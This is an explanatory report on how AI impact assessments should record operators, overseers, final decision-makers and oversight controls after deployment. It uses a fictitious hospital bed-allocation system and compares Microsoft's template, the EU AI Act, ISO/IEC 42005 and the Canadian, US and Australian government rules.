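# What AI Impact Assessments Should Record About Human Oversight After Deployment

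## What an impact assessment is and why it covers the time after release

An AI impact assessment is a written study of how an AI system may affect people and of the measures meant to prevent or repair harm. Assessors usually begin it before the system is released and revise it afterwards. They describe the system and its purpose, list the groups of people it affects, work out what could go wrong for each group, and say who has to act if it does.

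Impact assessments were used in other fields before they were applied to AI. The International Association for Impact Assessment, in its *General information*, defines impact assessment as "the process of identifying the future consequences of a current or proposed action". The National Environmental Policy Act brought such studies into US law. *Measuring Justice*, by the research institute Data & Society, mentions an early one that researchers wrote in 1970 on the Trans-Alaska Pipeline. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation later required companies that collect personal data to carry out a similar assessment.

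According to Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023), an impact assessment is a single process of documenting an undertaking, evaluating the impacts it might have and assigning responsibility for those impacts. Human oversight is part of assigning responsibility. The report also distinguishes impacts from harms. If a hiring algorithm makes more errors about women than about men, the difference in error rates is a measurable impact, and a woman's unfair exclusion from a job is a harm. People who oversee a system mostly see the measurements, while the harm happens elsewhere, to people they may never meet.

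Who writes the assessment varies. Under Microsoft's *Responsible AI Standard, v2*, the company's internal rulebook, the team that builds a system completes the assessment early in development and then reviews it with designated reviewers. Under Article 27 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, certain organisations that use high-risk systems must write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before first use, send the results to a public authority, and update the document when its contents go out of date. Recital 96 mentions both public bodies and private ones that provide public services such as healthcare. None of these organisations has to do this yet, because the rules for the listed high-risk uses apply from 2 December 2027, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a Slovenian regulator's summary of this year's amendments. An international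 standard, ISO/IEC's *AI system impact assessment* (2025), offers guidance to both developers and users.

Who reads an impact assessment matters. Data & Society uses Mark Bovens's definition of accountability, in which one party has to explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A review by colleagues can improve a design considerably, but by this definition it does not make the company accountable to anyone.

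### The hospital-bed example

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Guide* (2022) uses one fictitious system as its example throughout, the Hospital Employee and Resource Optimization System, or HEROS. HEROS predicts how long a patient will stay in hospital. Its developers trained it on the records of a single hospital: patients' medical histories, the type of surgery, how long each patient stayed, and past staffing and schedules. Nurses and administrative staff use the predictions to allocate beds to surgery patients in the recovery wing. Hospital administrators also use the system to schedule nurses' shifts, but the guide concentrates on bed allocation.

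Suppose HEROS predicts a three-day stay for a patient who will need five days. Staff who accept the prediction without checking it promise her bed to someone else from the fourth day, and she goes home before she has recovered. An overestimate keeps a patient in hospital longer than necessary, which can put the patient's job at risk and, on a full ward, leaves someone else waiting for a bed.

Microsoft expects the errors to affect some patients more than others. Predictions are likely to be worse for emergency patients than for scheduled ones, because emergency patients have more varied illnesses and injuries and some arrive without a medical history. The staff who read those predictions are also likely to be under more stress. Some patients from low-income backgrounds may have had short stays in the past for financial reasons, and a model that learns from those stays may predict short stays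 for them even when they are severely ill. Mantelero (2026), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI*, an advice note for EU-funded researchers, also links biased medical systems to the rights to health and to equal treatment.

In the low-income case, the prediction may be accurate, because a patient who cannot afford a fourth day may leave after three. Data & Society call this the specification dilemma: a system can do harm both when it fails to work as specified and when it works exactly as specified. An overseer who only compares predicted stays with actual ones would find nothing wrong in this case.

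### Provider and deployer

A system like this usually involves two organisations, a provider and a deployer. The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses it in its own work. These definitions are slightly simplified from Article 3 of the EU AI Act. In the hospital example, the software company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A hospital that built HEROS for its own wards would be both.

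Within the deployer, an operator runs the system day to day, and an overseer has the task of watching the system's behaviour and stepping in when it goes wrong. Sometimes the same person does both. The Act defines "operator" much more broadly, to include providers, importers and distributors.

The provider and the deployer each control only part of what oversight needs. The provider decides what the screen shows next to a prediction, whether a nurse can replace the prediction with her own estimate, and whether the system has a stop function. The deployer decides who oversees the system, how many patients that person is responsible for, what training they have had, and whether they may overrule the system without asking anyone. The EU AI Act divides responsibility in the same way. Under Article 14, the provider must build oversight measures into a high-risk system, identify measures for the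 deployer to carry out, or both. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Oversight depends on both the software's controls and the staff who use them, and either can fail on its own. A stop button does little good if nobody on the night shift has permission to press it, and a senior nurse with full authority can do little more if the software has no way of accepting a correction. A provider can describe the controls before it has any customers but cannot name the staff who will use them, while a hospital can name its staff but relies on the provider's instructions to know what the controls do. If an assessment by one of them omits the other's half, the reader cannot tell whether oversight will work.

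### Why the assessment does not end at release

Most impact assessments predict a system's effects before it exists, though Data & Society notes that investigators also carry them out afterwards to establish what went wrong. A forecast made before release leaves out a great deal about human oversight of AI. When the HEROS team fills in its form, there may be no hospital using the system yet, and so no overseers to describe.

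The system's accuracy can also change while the software stays the same. In Microsoft's example, hospital practices shift over time, and a model trained on the old data becomes less accurate. If surgeons adopted a technique that halved recovery times, HEROS would keep predicting the old ones. Other faults exist from the first day but are discovered only in use. The guide mentions a login system with infrared cameras that failed five times more often on weekend days. Monitoring revealed the pattern, which was caused by higher levels of infrared light in the places where people logged in at weekends.

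The way people use a system also changes. Staff might start refusing treatment when HEROS predicts a full ward, or insurers might deny claims for stays longer than it predicted. Microsoft classifies both as unsupported uses, meaning that the team neither designed nor tested the system for them. A team can list such uses in advance, as this one did, but someone has to monitor the system after release to find out whether any of them has begun.

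Monitoring already produces its own records. Providers in the EU collect and review experience from the use of their systems, which the Act calls post-market monitoring, and deployers of high-risk systems keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. An impact assessment doesn't need to copy all of this. But a log is useful only if somebody reads it and is free to act on it, and the assessment is the natural place to record who that is. The duty to update a FRIA is another reason to name someone. Under Article 27, the duty begins when the deployer considers that something in the assessment has changed, and a hospital that has given nobody the job of looking for changes may never do so.

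### Three ways to involve a person

How much an overseer can do about a bad prediction depends largely on her position between the system's output and the resulting action. Three arrangements are common.

- **Approval.** A person approves each output before it takes effect. HEROS proposes a bed allocation and nothing happens until a member of staff confirms it. If nobody is there, the system waits. Engineers often call this a "human in the loop".
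- **Supervision.** The system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. Allocations go through unless somebody objects, so if nobody is there the mistakes go through as well. The usual name is "human on the loop".
- **Alert only.** The system runs unattended and calls a person when an alert fires, for instance because a prediction lies outside a preset range.

The alert-only arrangement takes the least staff time, but it makes the strong assumption that the system can detect when a case is beyond its abilities. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for the EU's own institutions, examined assumptions like this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A law firm's summary, Fox Rothschild's *12 Myths About Automated Decision-Making Systems Per the EDPS* (2025), lists as one myth that automated systems reliably hand over to people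 in unusual situations. Most cannot detect their own limits accurately enough to do so. A wrong prediction of three days for a patient with a rare complication may look just like a correct one for another patient, and then no alert fires.

Approval seems the safest of the three, but its value depends on whether the approver really judges each case. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends, can weaken that judgment. The bias is not specific to recent AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that researchers documented it long ago in aviation, and that psychologists understand it mainly as misplaced attention. A nurse who has confirmed two hundred sensible predictions in a row may confirm the next one without opening the patient's file, and the form will still record a human decision even though the machine's output determined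 it.

Providers and deployers each control some of the causes of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier list interface design and the way information is presented, which the provider controls, as well as workload, training, working environment and whether people are held accountable for the outcomes of their decisions, which the deployer controls. Tiredness and conscientiousness also affect it. Yet the EU AI Act explicitly requires only the provider to make overseers aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier think this fits the psychology poorly, and they read an equivalent duty for deployers into the requirement that staff be competent and trained. That reading is plausible, though the Act does not state it.

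Teaching overseers to distrust the system is also not enough, because they can discount its output too heavily. A ward that keeps overruling correct predictions wastes beds that other patients need. It takes records from actual use to tell whether overseers trust the output too much or too little. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a single decision will rarely reveal automation bias, so an expert would want to examine many decisions and might check the time stamps to see how long each one took.

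The right arrangement depends on the risk. A checklist from the EDPS (2026) calls for more formal and fail-safe oversight where the risk to people's rights is high, and accepts lighter approaches where it is low. The right arrangement can differ within one system. Staff can usually fix a poor shift schedule by the next day, but withdrawing a bed too early may do lasting damage. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Impact Assessment Template* (2022), the blank form that goes with the guide, therefore asks teams to describe the role of humans separately for each intended use.

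### What the assessment has to settle

For the time after release, an assessment has three questions to answer about human control:

1. Who operates, troubleshoots and oversees the system?
2. Who has the final say on whether it is safe enough to go on, and on whether to scale it up?
3. Which controls are built into it, so that people can see, correct, limit or stop what it does?

These questions are worth keeping separate because a good answer to one can hide a missing answer to another. A nurse may be able to override HEROS by replacing a single prediction, but have no power to halt it for the whole ward. The hospital's director may have that power but never hear about the overrides. If the software has no halt function, it hardly matters who has the authority to halt it.

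"Scaling" in the second question can mean extending an existing system to more people or uses, or giving it more autonomy. Microsoft gives the example of a system that predicts hospital stays and was trained on data from UK hospitals. It advises developers to retrain the system on data from hospitals in another country before anyone uses it there. Without retraining, the system would still produce predictions, with no outward sign that they had become unreliable, so someone needs the authority to refuse its use there. A hospital that moves HEROS from approval to alert-only is also scaling it, even if the number of patients stays the same.

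A scaling decision can also be a decision to train or release a more capable model. For example, a company with a general-purpose language model in service might consider training a successor with far more computing power. The concern is what the successor will be able to do, and an assessment of the current model may be little help in predicting that. The EU AI Act has a separate term for this danger, "systemic risk", which Article 3 ties to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The provider makes this decision, usually without consulting its customers. A hospital whose software relies on the model might first encounter the successor in a routine update.

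## What laws, standards and templates ask about who runs and oversees the system

Under requirement A5.1 of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, every team must identify who is responsible for troubleshooting, managing, operating, overseeing and controlling its system during and after deployment. The team then records these people and their responsibilities in the impact assessment. The requirement covers all of the company's AI systems, including those that could do little harm, but it is an internal rule with no legal force.

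The EU AI Act has one article about the people who oversee a high-risk system and another about the impact assessment, with little connection between them. Other governments have mostly written rules for their own departments, which vary in how much they require about the people who run and oversee a system.

### Microsoft's two-column question

Requirement A5.1 appears as a two-column table in the blank form that Microsoft (2022) released for others to copy. The team lists the responsible people on the left and describes their oversight and control responsibilities on the right. It fills in a new table for each intended use, so the HEROS team would need one for bed allocation and another for nurses' shifts.

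The five verbs in the question stand for different jobs. Microsoft's form does not define them, but on a hospital ward they might apply like this. A nurse operates HEROS by looking up a patient's predicted stay and assigning a bed. A technician troubleshoots it by finding out why no predictions have appeared since midnight. Another person manages it by looking after user accounts, settings and updates. Someone oversees it by comparing last month's predictions with the actual stays, and whoever has the authority to switch it off for the whole wing controls it. In a small clinic, one person might do all five jobs. In a large hospital, they probably belong to different departments, some of which are staffed only during the day.

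Neither column heading requires a name, working hours or a substitute. Microsoft requires more detail about the people who review the form. The team identifies them near the start, and each reviewer's name and role are recorded at the end with the date of the review. A team could therefore submit a form that names every reviewer but identifies the people who will oversee the system only as "hospital staff".

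The full model answer for bed allocation in Microsoft's guide to the form lists the hospital administrators and their development team, and gives their responsibilities as "overseeing the day-to-day operations of the system and troubleshooting issues that arise". This only illustrates the kind of thing that belongs in the table, and shouldn't be taken as Microsoft's idea of a complete record. But people who fill in forms tend to imitate the example, and a hospital that imitated this one would leave out most of what a reader needs to know.

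The answer lists two groups and two responsibilities but doesn't indicate which group has which. The "development team" could be the hospital's own programmers or the software company's, and the difference would matter if the system failed overnight. Microsoft notes elsewhere in the guide that a major outage would be particularly problematic in an emergency. The answer also omits who operates, manages and controls the system, so a reader cannot tell who could halt HEROS.

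The nurses are also missing from the oversight table. The form covers them under a separate question about who will use the outputs to make decisions, where the model answer includes "hospital staff". As a result, the people who see each prediction alongside the patient it concerns have no documented responsibility for oversight. Yet one of the possible harms in Microsoft's guide is that a system allocates beds without human oversight and approval and so compromises a patient's recovery. If human approval is meant to prevent that harm, the oversight table should include the people who give it.

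### The five-step scale

For each intended use, the team also has to choose one of five descriptions of the role of humans. Microsoft orders them from the least human involvement to the most and illustrates them with a program that generates keywords from text. Carried over to bed allocation, they would look roughly like this:

1. HEROS allocates beds by itself. Staff deal with a problem when the system raises an alert, for example because a patient's record has arrived in the wrong format, and do not otherwise oversee it.
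2. HEROS allocates most beds by itself but can hand cases over. Administrators can configure it to alert staff when its confidence in a prediction falls below a threshold.
3. HEROS allocates most beds by itself and must hand cases over. It alerts staff below the threshold however the administrators have configured it.
4. Staff see each allocation before it takes effect and can intervene. If they do nothing, it goes ahead.
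5. Nothing happens until a member of staff approves the allocation.

The fifth description matches approval, the fourth matches supervision, and the first three are all forms of the alert-only arrangement. The finer division at the lower end is useful because the second and third descriptions differ mainly in whether administrators can configure the alert. If they can, as in the second, a ward that finds the alerts tiresome can lower the threshold until they stop, and the form will still describe a system that hands difficult cases to people. An assessment of such a system should record who may change the setting. The second and third descriptions also both rely on the software's own measure of confidence, so the EDPS's warning about automatic hand-over applies to them.

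The scale is less helpful for judging whether the oversight is workable. If the recovery wing admits forty patients a day and a nurse needs five minutes to compare each prediction with the patient's file, approval takes three hours and twenty minutes of nursing time a day. A team can mark the fifth description without checking whether any nurse has that time.

The form also allows only one mark per intended use, although the oversight arrangement may change over the day. A hospital might require approval for allocations when the ward is fully staffed, but let them go through at night unless the one nurse on duty objects. With a single mark, the form would not show the weaker night arrangement.

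The form also does not connect the mark to the two-column table, so a team could mark approval and then list only administrators who never see an individual allocation. The guide has no sample answer for the scale, so it is unclear which description Microsoft had in mind for HEROS, though hospital staff who use predictions to allocate beds would normally approve each allocation.

### A fuller answer for the hospital

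A hospital could answer Microsoft's question much better in half a page. The entries below are invented and assume that nurses approve every allocation.

| Role | Duty | Hours of cover | Training | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior nurse on the recovery wing (operator) | Compares each predicted stay with the patient's file, then confirms or overrides it | Every shift | Half a day on reading predictions, including why they are less reliable for emergency patients | Second senior nurse on the same shift |
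| Bed manager (overseer) | Reviews overrides and early discharges every week; may halt HEROS for the wing | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | One day on accuracy figures and automation bias | Deputy bed manager by day; night site manager from 18:00 and at weekends |
| System administrator (manages the system) | Looks after accounts, settings and updates; changes alert settings only with the bed manager's agreement | Weekdays, 8:00 to 18:00 | Software company's administrator course | Second administrator |
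| Hospital IT desk (troubleshooter) | Restores service after an outage and tells the wing to return to manual bed lists | Day and night | Outage drill twice a year | On-call technician |
| Software company's support team (troubleshooter) | Investigates predictions that the hospital reports as wrong | Weekdays, with a reply within four hours | Briefing on the hospital's wards and patient groups | Second support engineer |

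The hours column shows a weakness that neither of Microsoft's columns would show. From Friday evening to Monday morning, nobody looks for patterns in the errors, and nobody at the software company investigates them. Nurses can still override single predictions, but only the night site manager can halt the system, so that manager needs the same training as the bed manager. Hospitals could easily overlook this training because a substitute's main job is usually something else.

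There is a reasonable case for listing roles instead of names, as the table does, because names go out of date quickly, shift workers change every few hours, and some staff may not want their names in a document that outsiders can read. But a role can be vacant for months while the assessment still looks complete. A sensible compromise is to name the people with lasting responsibilities, such as the bed manager, and refer to the duty roster for the rest. The hospital can then leave the names out of any version it publishes. Someone with access to the full record should be able to find out who was responsible at a given hour.

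Such a table needs regular updates. Microsoft requires teams to update the assessment at least once a year, when they add an intended use, and before each new release stage, but not when staff change. If a bed manager resigned, a hospital that followed only Microsoft's timetable could have the wrong person in the table for almost a year, so it should also update the entry whenever someone new takes over one of these roles.

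### The people an EU deployer must assign

Deployers of high-risk systems in the EU will have a legal duty to appoint overseers. Under Article 26(2) of the AI Act, overseers must have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also be "natural persons", the legal term for human beings as opposed to companies or public bodies. A hospital therefore cannot fulfil the duty by making its quality department responsible in general, or by having a second program check the first.

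The Act does not define the four conditions in this article, but each one excludes a different sort of unsuitable overseer. An experienced recovery nurse is competent to judge how long a patient needs, but may have had no training in how HEROS goes wrong. A data analyst may understand the software's faults without being able to judge a patient's recovery. Someone with both kinds of knowledge still lacks authority if she has to call the bed office before keeping a patient another day. Support is the vaguest condition, but it presumably includes enough time to do the work and someone to call when the software behaves oddly.

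The EU's code of practice for companies that develop general-purpose AI models gives some idea of what support could mean in practice. Developers must provide staff, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing resources to the people responsible for systemic risk, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains how to interpret the rules on this responsibility. The code does not apply to hospitals, and an overseer on a ward has little use for computing power. But a bed manager without staff time or access to the override records could hardly do the job in the table above.

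Deployers must assign overseers, but Article 26(3), as reproduced in RGPD.com's *Article 26*, leaves them free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures the provider has indicated. This is sensible, since a twelve-bed clinic and a university hospital could not follow the same staffing plan. However, it means an inspector has no fixed number of overseers or hours to check a hospital against. She has to judge whether the arrangement suits the particular ward, and she needs a written account of it to do so.

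Article 26(2) itself requires a deployer to assign suitable people, but not to record who they are or how they meet the conditions. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says that in practice teams point to an organisational chart and assume that it is enough. It gives no figures, so it is unclear how common this is. A chart of HEROS's hospital, for example, would show that the ward nurses report to the head of nursing, but not who had completed the training, who was on duty on a particular night, or whether a nurse could overrule a prediction without permission.

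This summer's amendments to the Act relaxed a related rule on AI literacy, which applies to staff in general. Lewis Silkin (2026), a law firm, explains that providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a sufficient level. The firm adds that the more specific requirements for competence and training in Article 26(2) remain, and the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* has the same four conditions as before. A hospital could therefore satisfy the general rule with an introductory course for everyone and still fail to prepare its overseers.

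### The oversight entry in a fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires the written account, but it applies to fewer organisations than Article 26. It covers public bodies and private providers of public services that use a system from Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, except for critical infrastructure. It also covers any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A private employer that ranks job applicants with a high-risk system has to assign overseers under Article 26 but normally does not have to write a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA).

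It is unclear whether HEROS would fall under Article 27. Annex III includes systems for triaging emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare services. A tool that predicts how long a surgery patient will occupy a bed is similar to both but not clearly either. If HEROS counted as high-risk only because it was part of a regulated medical device, Article 27 would not apply, because it covers only Annex III systems. A hospital would need legal advice. Suppose its lawyers conclude that Article 27 does apply.

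The hospital then has to cover six matters, which the European Commission's online text of the Act lists in order:

- the deployer's processes in which it will use the system
- the period of time and the frequency of use
- the categories of people likely to be affected
- the specific risks of harm to them
- the human oversight measures
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including its internal governance and its arrangements for complaints

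For the oversight entry, the deployer must give only "a description of the implementation of human oversight measures", following the provider's instructions for use. This wording covers the measures and only implies the people who carry them out. A hospital might write that nurses confirm every allocation on screen as described in the software manual. That would describe a measure and its implementation, but the authority that received it would not learn how many nurses there were, how they were trained or what authority they had.

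Such an answer is arguably insufficient. A deployer implements oversight largely by assigning people to it, and Article 26(2) requires it to assign people who meet four conditions. A description that omits these people leaves out most of what the deployer does. The counterargument is that legislators could have asked for names or qualifications if they had wanted them, as they in effect did for the affected groups in the same list. The first reading seems better, because the second makes the entry little more than a copy of the provider's manual. But Article 27 does not refer to Article 26, and no authority has yet had to decide the matter.

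Two other entries can make the oversight entry more informative. The second entry requires the hospital to describe when and how often it will use HEROS. If the hospital writes "continuously" and also records that the overseer works on weekdays from eight to six, a reader can see that HEROS will run when the overseer is off duty. The last entry covers internal governance, so it is a natural place to name the person the overseer must inform when patients start going home too early.

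Article 27 also lets a deployer rely, in similar cases, on an earlier FRIA or on an assessment by the provider, but this suits some entries better than others. A hospital group introducing HEROS at a second site could reasonably reuse its description of the affected patients, but it could not safely reuse the oversight entry, because the second hospital has different staff and perhaps no senior nurse at night. The provider's assessment would be an even worse source for that entry, since the provider does not know who works there.

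Many hospitals will already have written a data protection impact assessment for the same system. Where that assessment meets one of the obligations in Article 27, the FRIA complements it. The hospital may then have two documents about the same ward, written by different departments, and should make sure that both list the same overseers.

### The draft template and the new dates

Deployers will have to follow a set layout for their FRIA. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the Act, must produce a questionnaire for them, and a draft is out for comment. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, a notice of 16 November 2026, the AI Office wrote the draft with help from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The draft follows the order of Article 27(1) and has questions to guide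 deployers through each part. An accompanying explanatory notice covers, among other things, how the deployer's duty relates to the provider's.

The Commission is accepting feedback on the draft until 15 January 2027 and has invited deployers to test it on one of their own systems, with applications due by 4 December. Once the template is final, deployers must use it and send the completed version to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The Commission also plans to offer the template as an online tool.

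The template will probably influence what hospitals record more than the single line in Article 27. People will find out the overseer's working hours if the template has a field for them, but if it has only one large box for "oversight measures", they may well paste in a paragraph from the manual. Deployers who take part in the test are well placed to notice the difference, because they will be answering about real staff. The choice of fields matters even more in an online form, because the person filling it in may never look at Article 27.

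A fuller questionnaire would mean more work for deployers, while the AI Office's task under Article 27(5) is to help them comply "in a simplified manner". The extra work for oversight would be small, though, because a hospital that has properly assigned its overseers already knows who they are, when they work and what training they have had. A hospital that finds the questions difficult to answer has usually not finished assigning its overseers.

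Civil society groups have also produced a questionnaire, in *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights. AlgorithmWatch and Michele Loi made a large contribution to the questionnaire. The guide is written for deployers, especially public authorities, and divides the assessment into five phases. It has no legal force, and completing it will not replace the official template, but hospitals can use it now, while the official template is still a draft.

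The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July 2026 that amends the AI Act, postponed the duties for Annex III systems, including the assignment of overseers and the FRIA, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Commission had published the wider package of proposals in November 2025, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The final text came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

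According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a system that was on the EU market before 2 December 2027 comes under the high-risk requirements only if someone substantially modifies it after that date. But providers and deployers of systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. So if a private clinic bought HEROS in early 2027 and the software never changed substantially, the clinic might never have to write a FRIA for it. A public hospital with the same software could probably wait until 2030.

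For AI in products already covered by safety legislation, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Orrick gives the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delays, but that applies mostly to providers, who need to know how to build and test their systems. A hospital can decide who watches HEROS at night without a technical standard, so it could record that decision now.

### An international standard and three governments

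ISO/IEC 42005, the 2025 standard on AI system impact assessment, is voluntary guidance. Its clause on responsibilities, 5.6, mainly concerns who carries out, contributes to and reviews the assessment, rather than who is responsible for the running system. An organisation can assign a lead author and a legal reviewer to the document and still have nobody overseeing the system on a hospital ward on a Sunday. Anyone who uses the standard should list the two groups of people separately, because a heading such as "roles and responsibilities" could cover either.

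Canada bases its human oversight requirements on a system's level of risk. The Treasury Board's 2019 *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before they use a system to make or support decisions about people. The score places the system at one of four impact levels. Systems at the two lower levels may decide without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. Staff training requirements also increase with the level.

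In Canada the level of risk determines the minimum, whereas a Microsoft team marks whichever of the five descriptions fits its design, and no rule on the form requires a dangerous system to be near the top of the scale. The Canadian questionnaire is less demanding about identifying people, though. One question is whether the department has assigned accountability for the design, development, maintenance and improvement of the system, and a department can truthfully answer "yes" without saying who is accountable.

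In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21, which sets minimum practices for federal agencies using "high-impact" AI. This roughly means systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The required practices include an impact assessment, adequate training for the people who operate the system, and suitable human oversight and accountability. Because training and oversight are separate duties from the assessment, the evidence for them may end up in separate files, and a reader of the assessment alone might not learn who the operators were.

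Australia's Digital Transformation Agency offers an AI impact assessment tool to accompany the federal government's policy on the responsible use of AI. The second version of that policy, from December 2025, requires agencies to have an accountable owner for each AI use within its scope, which gives a reader one person to ask. But that owner may work in a head office and not be the person overseeing the system on duty, so the record for a system like HEROS would still need to include the nurses, the bed manager and the technicians.

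### Names, roles and omissions compared

In the table below, "by role" means a job title is enough. The Canadian, American and Australian entries refer to the versions described above.

| Text | Legal force | How it identifies the people who run or oversee the system | What it requires about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft requirement A5.1 and template | Internal company rule | By role; names are optional | Their oversight and control responsibilities |
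| EU AI Act, Article 26(2) | Binding on deployers of high-risk systems; from 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses | Deployers must assign individual people but need not record their names under this paragraph | Competence, training, authority and support |
| EU AI Act, Article 27(1) | Binding on certain deployers from 2 December 2027 | Not expressly | A description of how the deployer implements the oversight measures |
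| ISO/IEC 42005, clause 5.6 | Voluntary guidance | Not in this clause, which mainly concerns the people who carry out the assessment | Nothing specific to overseers |
| Canada's directive and questionnaire | Binding on federal departments | Not by name; a yes-or-no question about accountability | A human final decision at the two higher impact levels; more training as the level rises |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Binding on federal agencies for high-impact AI | By role, as the people who operate the system | Adequate training and suitable oversight, as duties separate from the assessment |
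| Australia's policy on AI in government | Binding on federal agencies within its scope | An accountable owner for each AI use in scope | Accountability for that use |

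## What they ask about who has the final say on safety and scaling

A hospital may have a capable overseer on every shift and still not know who can refuse another ward's request for the same software. Forms and policies often put this decision under a heading such as "approval" or "sign-off", which can cover four different acts: completing the assessment, reviewing the answers and sending back the weak ones, accepting the remaining risk, and deciding whether to expand, restrict or stop the system. The remaining risk is the harm that may still happen once every planned safeguard is in place.

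People who complete or review an impact assessment are judging a document, which is separate from deciding, on behalf of patients, whether to accept a risk or expand a system. A reviewer can confirm that the HEROS team has thoroughly described the danger to emergency patients without agreeing that the hospital should take that risk.

### Microsoft's sign-off table

In the sign-off table at the end of Microsoft's template, each reviewer is to confirm that the document benefited from collaborative work and different expertise within the team. This statement concerns how the team wrote the assessment, so a reviewer could honestly confirm it for a system she thought too dangerous to release. At a minimum, the team's PM, who manages the product, should verify that the assessment is complete.

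Under requirement A1.2 of Microsoft's standard, the team must get all required approvals before development starts. HEROS has no error rates at that stage, so an approver can agree that it is worth building but cannot judge how many patients it will send home too early.

The harder decisions come later, when teams have to set release criteria for human oversight and test a nearly finished version against them. Suppose the HEROS team requires nurses to catch nine out of ten planted errors, and in the test they catch six. Under A5.7, the team must consult the reviewers named in the assessment and document a plan for managing the gap until the team can close it. For a "sensitive use", the team also consults Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI. HEROS would almost certainly qualify, because the triggers include effects on access to healthcare and a risk of physical injury.

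If the team then releases HEROS without closing the gap, somebody has accepted a known risk. But A5.7 gives the reviewers no express veto and does not require the plan to name who accepted it. The same problem arises if evidence after release shows that HEROS is unfit for bed allocation. A3.7 lets the team withdraw that use from its customer materials and warn customers, fix the fault, or discontinue the system. These options would affect a hospital very differently, and it would want to know who chose between them.

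One question in the template comes close to addressing who has the final say: "Who will make decisions about whether to employ the system for particular tasks?" But it belongs to a goal about communication and is meant to establish who needs the system's documentation. For HEROS, the answer would probably be someone in the hospital's management. A hospital that borrows the form could ask for that person's name and state that they may refuse.

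### Approval under government rules and ISO/IEC 42005

Canada's directive is clearer about who must approve running a system. As issued in 2019, it requires no special approval at the two lower impact levels. At the third level, the department's deputy head, its most senior civil servant, must approve the system. At the fourth and highest level, approval must come from outside the department, from the Treasury Board.

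In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 makes accepting a risk a separate part of the impact assessment for high-impact AI, and the person who accepts the risk must sign. The assessment also includes a review by someone in the agency who did not work on the system. The agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice, such as human oversight, for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer tracks the waivers and reports them to the Office of Management and Budget.

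This leaves a much better record than a plan for managing a gap does. If a federal hospital ran a high-impact version of HEROS without one of the required practices, an investigator could ask for the waiver and see who made the decision. Without a waiver, the hospital would have to stop using the system.

In Australia, each agency has an accountable official, who answers for how it carries out the government's AI policy, and an accountable owner for each AI use. The owner may not have the final say, though she is an obvious candidate for it. If an executive committee decides which offices receive the system, she could have to answer for an expansion she advised against. The assessment should then include both her advice and the committee's decision.

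The ISO/IEC (2025) standard has separate clauses on performing the assessment (5.8), the approval process (5.11), and monitoring and review (5.12), all in the part on running an assessment process. An organisation could therefore approve the assessment under 5.11 and never record who decided to keep the system in use. Its own procedure should specify whether an approval permits publishing the assessment, starting the system, or extending it.

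Under the EU AI Act, a hospital does not need the market surveillance authority to approve its FRIA before it starts using the system, and Article 27 does not require anyone at the hospital to sign it. But under Article 26(5), a deployer must suspend a high-risk system, and inform the provider and the authority, if it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

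The deployer is an organisation, though, and its staff may become suspicious at different times. If the bed manager becomes worried on Friday but the medical director doesn't hear about it until Tuesday, the patients' safety over the weekend depends on whether the bed manager is allowed to suspend the system herself.

### When someone has to decide again

A person accepts a risk for a particular system in a particular setting. When either changes, someone has to decide again whether to accept it, so the rules for updating an assessment are also relevant to who has the final say.

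Requirement A1.3 of Microsoft's standard requires an update when a system gains a new intended use, even if the yearly update isn't due. Microsoft's template describes an intended use by who will use the system, for what task, and where. A second ward has different nurses in a different place, so the HEROS team should treat it as a new use, though a hurried team might regard bed allocation as one use wherever it happens.

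Now suppose the original ward moves from approval to alert-only, while the users, task and place stay the same. Unless the team treats the move as a new release stage, they could leave it out of the assessment until the annual update, even though nurses would no longer be checking the allocations.

Article 27(2) of the AI Act covers this case better, because a change in the oversight measures is itself a reason to update a FRIA, but the article sets no regular interval for updates. A hospital could sensibly combine the two rules by reviewing the assessment every year and whenever one of the six matters changes.

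OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and EU rules for its most capable models, adds a third kind of trigger. When OpenAI accepts the remaining risk, it documents why, and which reasonably foreseeable conditions might invalidate that justification. For HEROS, the justification might depend on emergency patients making up less than a fifth of admissions. If their share rises to a quarter, the medical director has to reconsider. Staff can monitor a number like this much more easily than they can keep asking whether anything important has changed.

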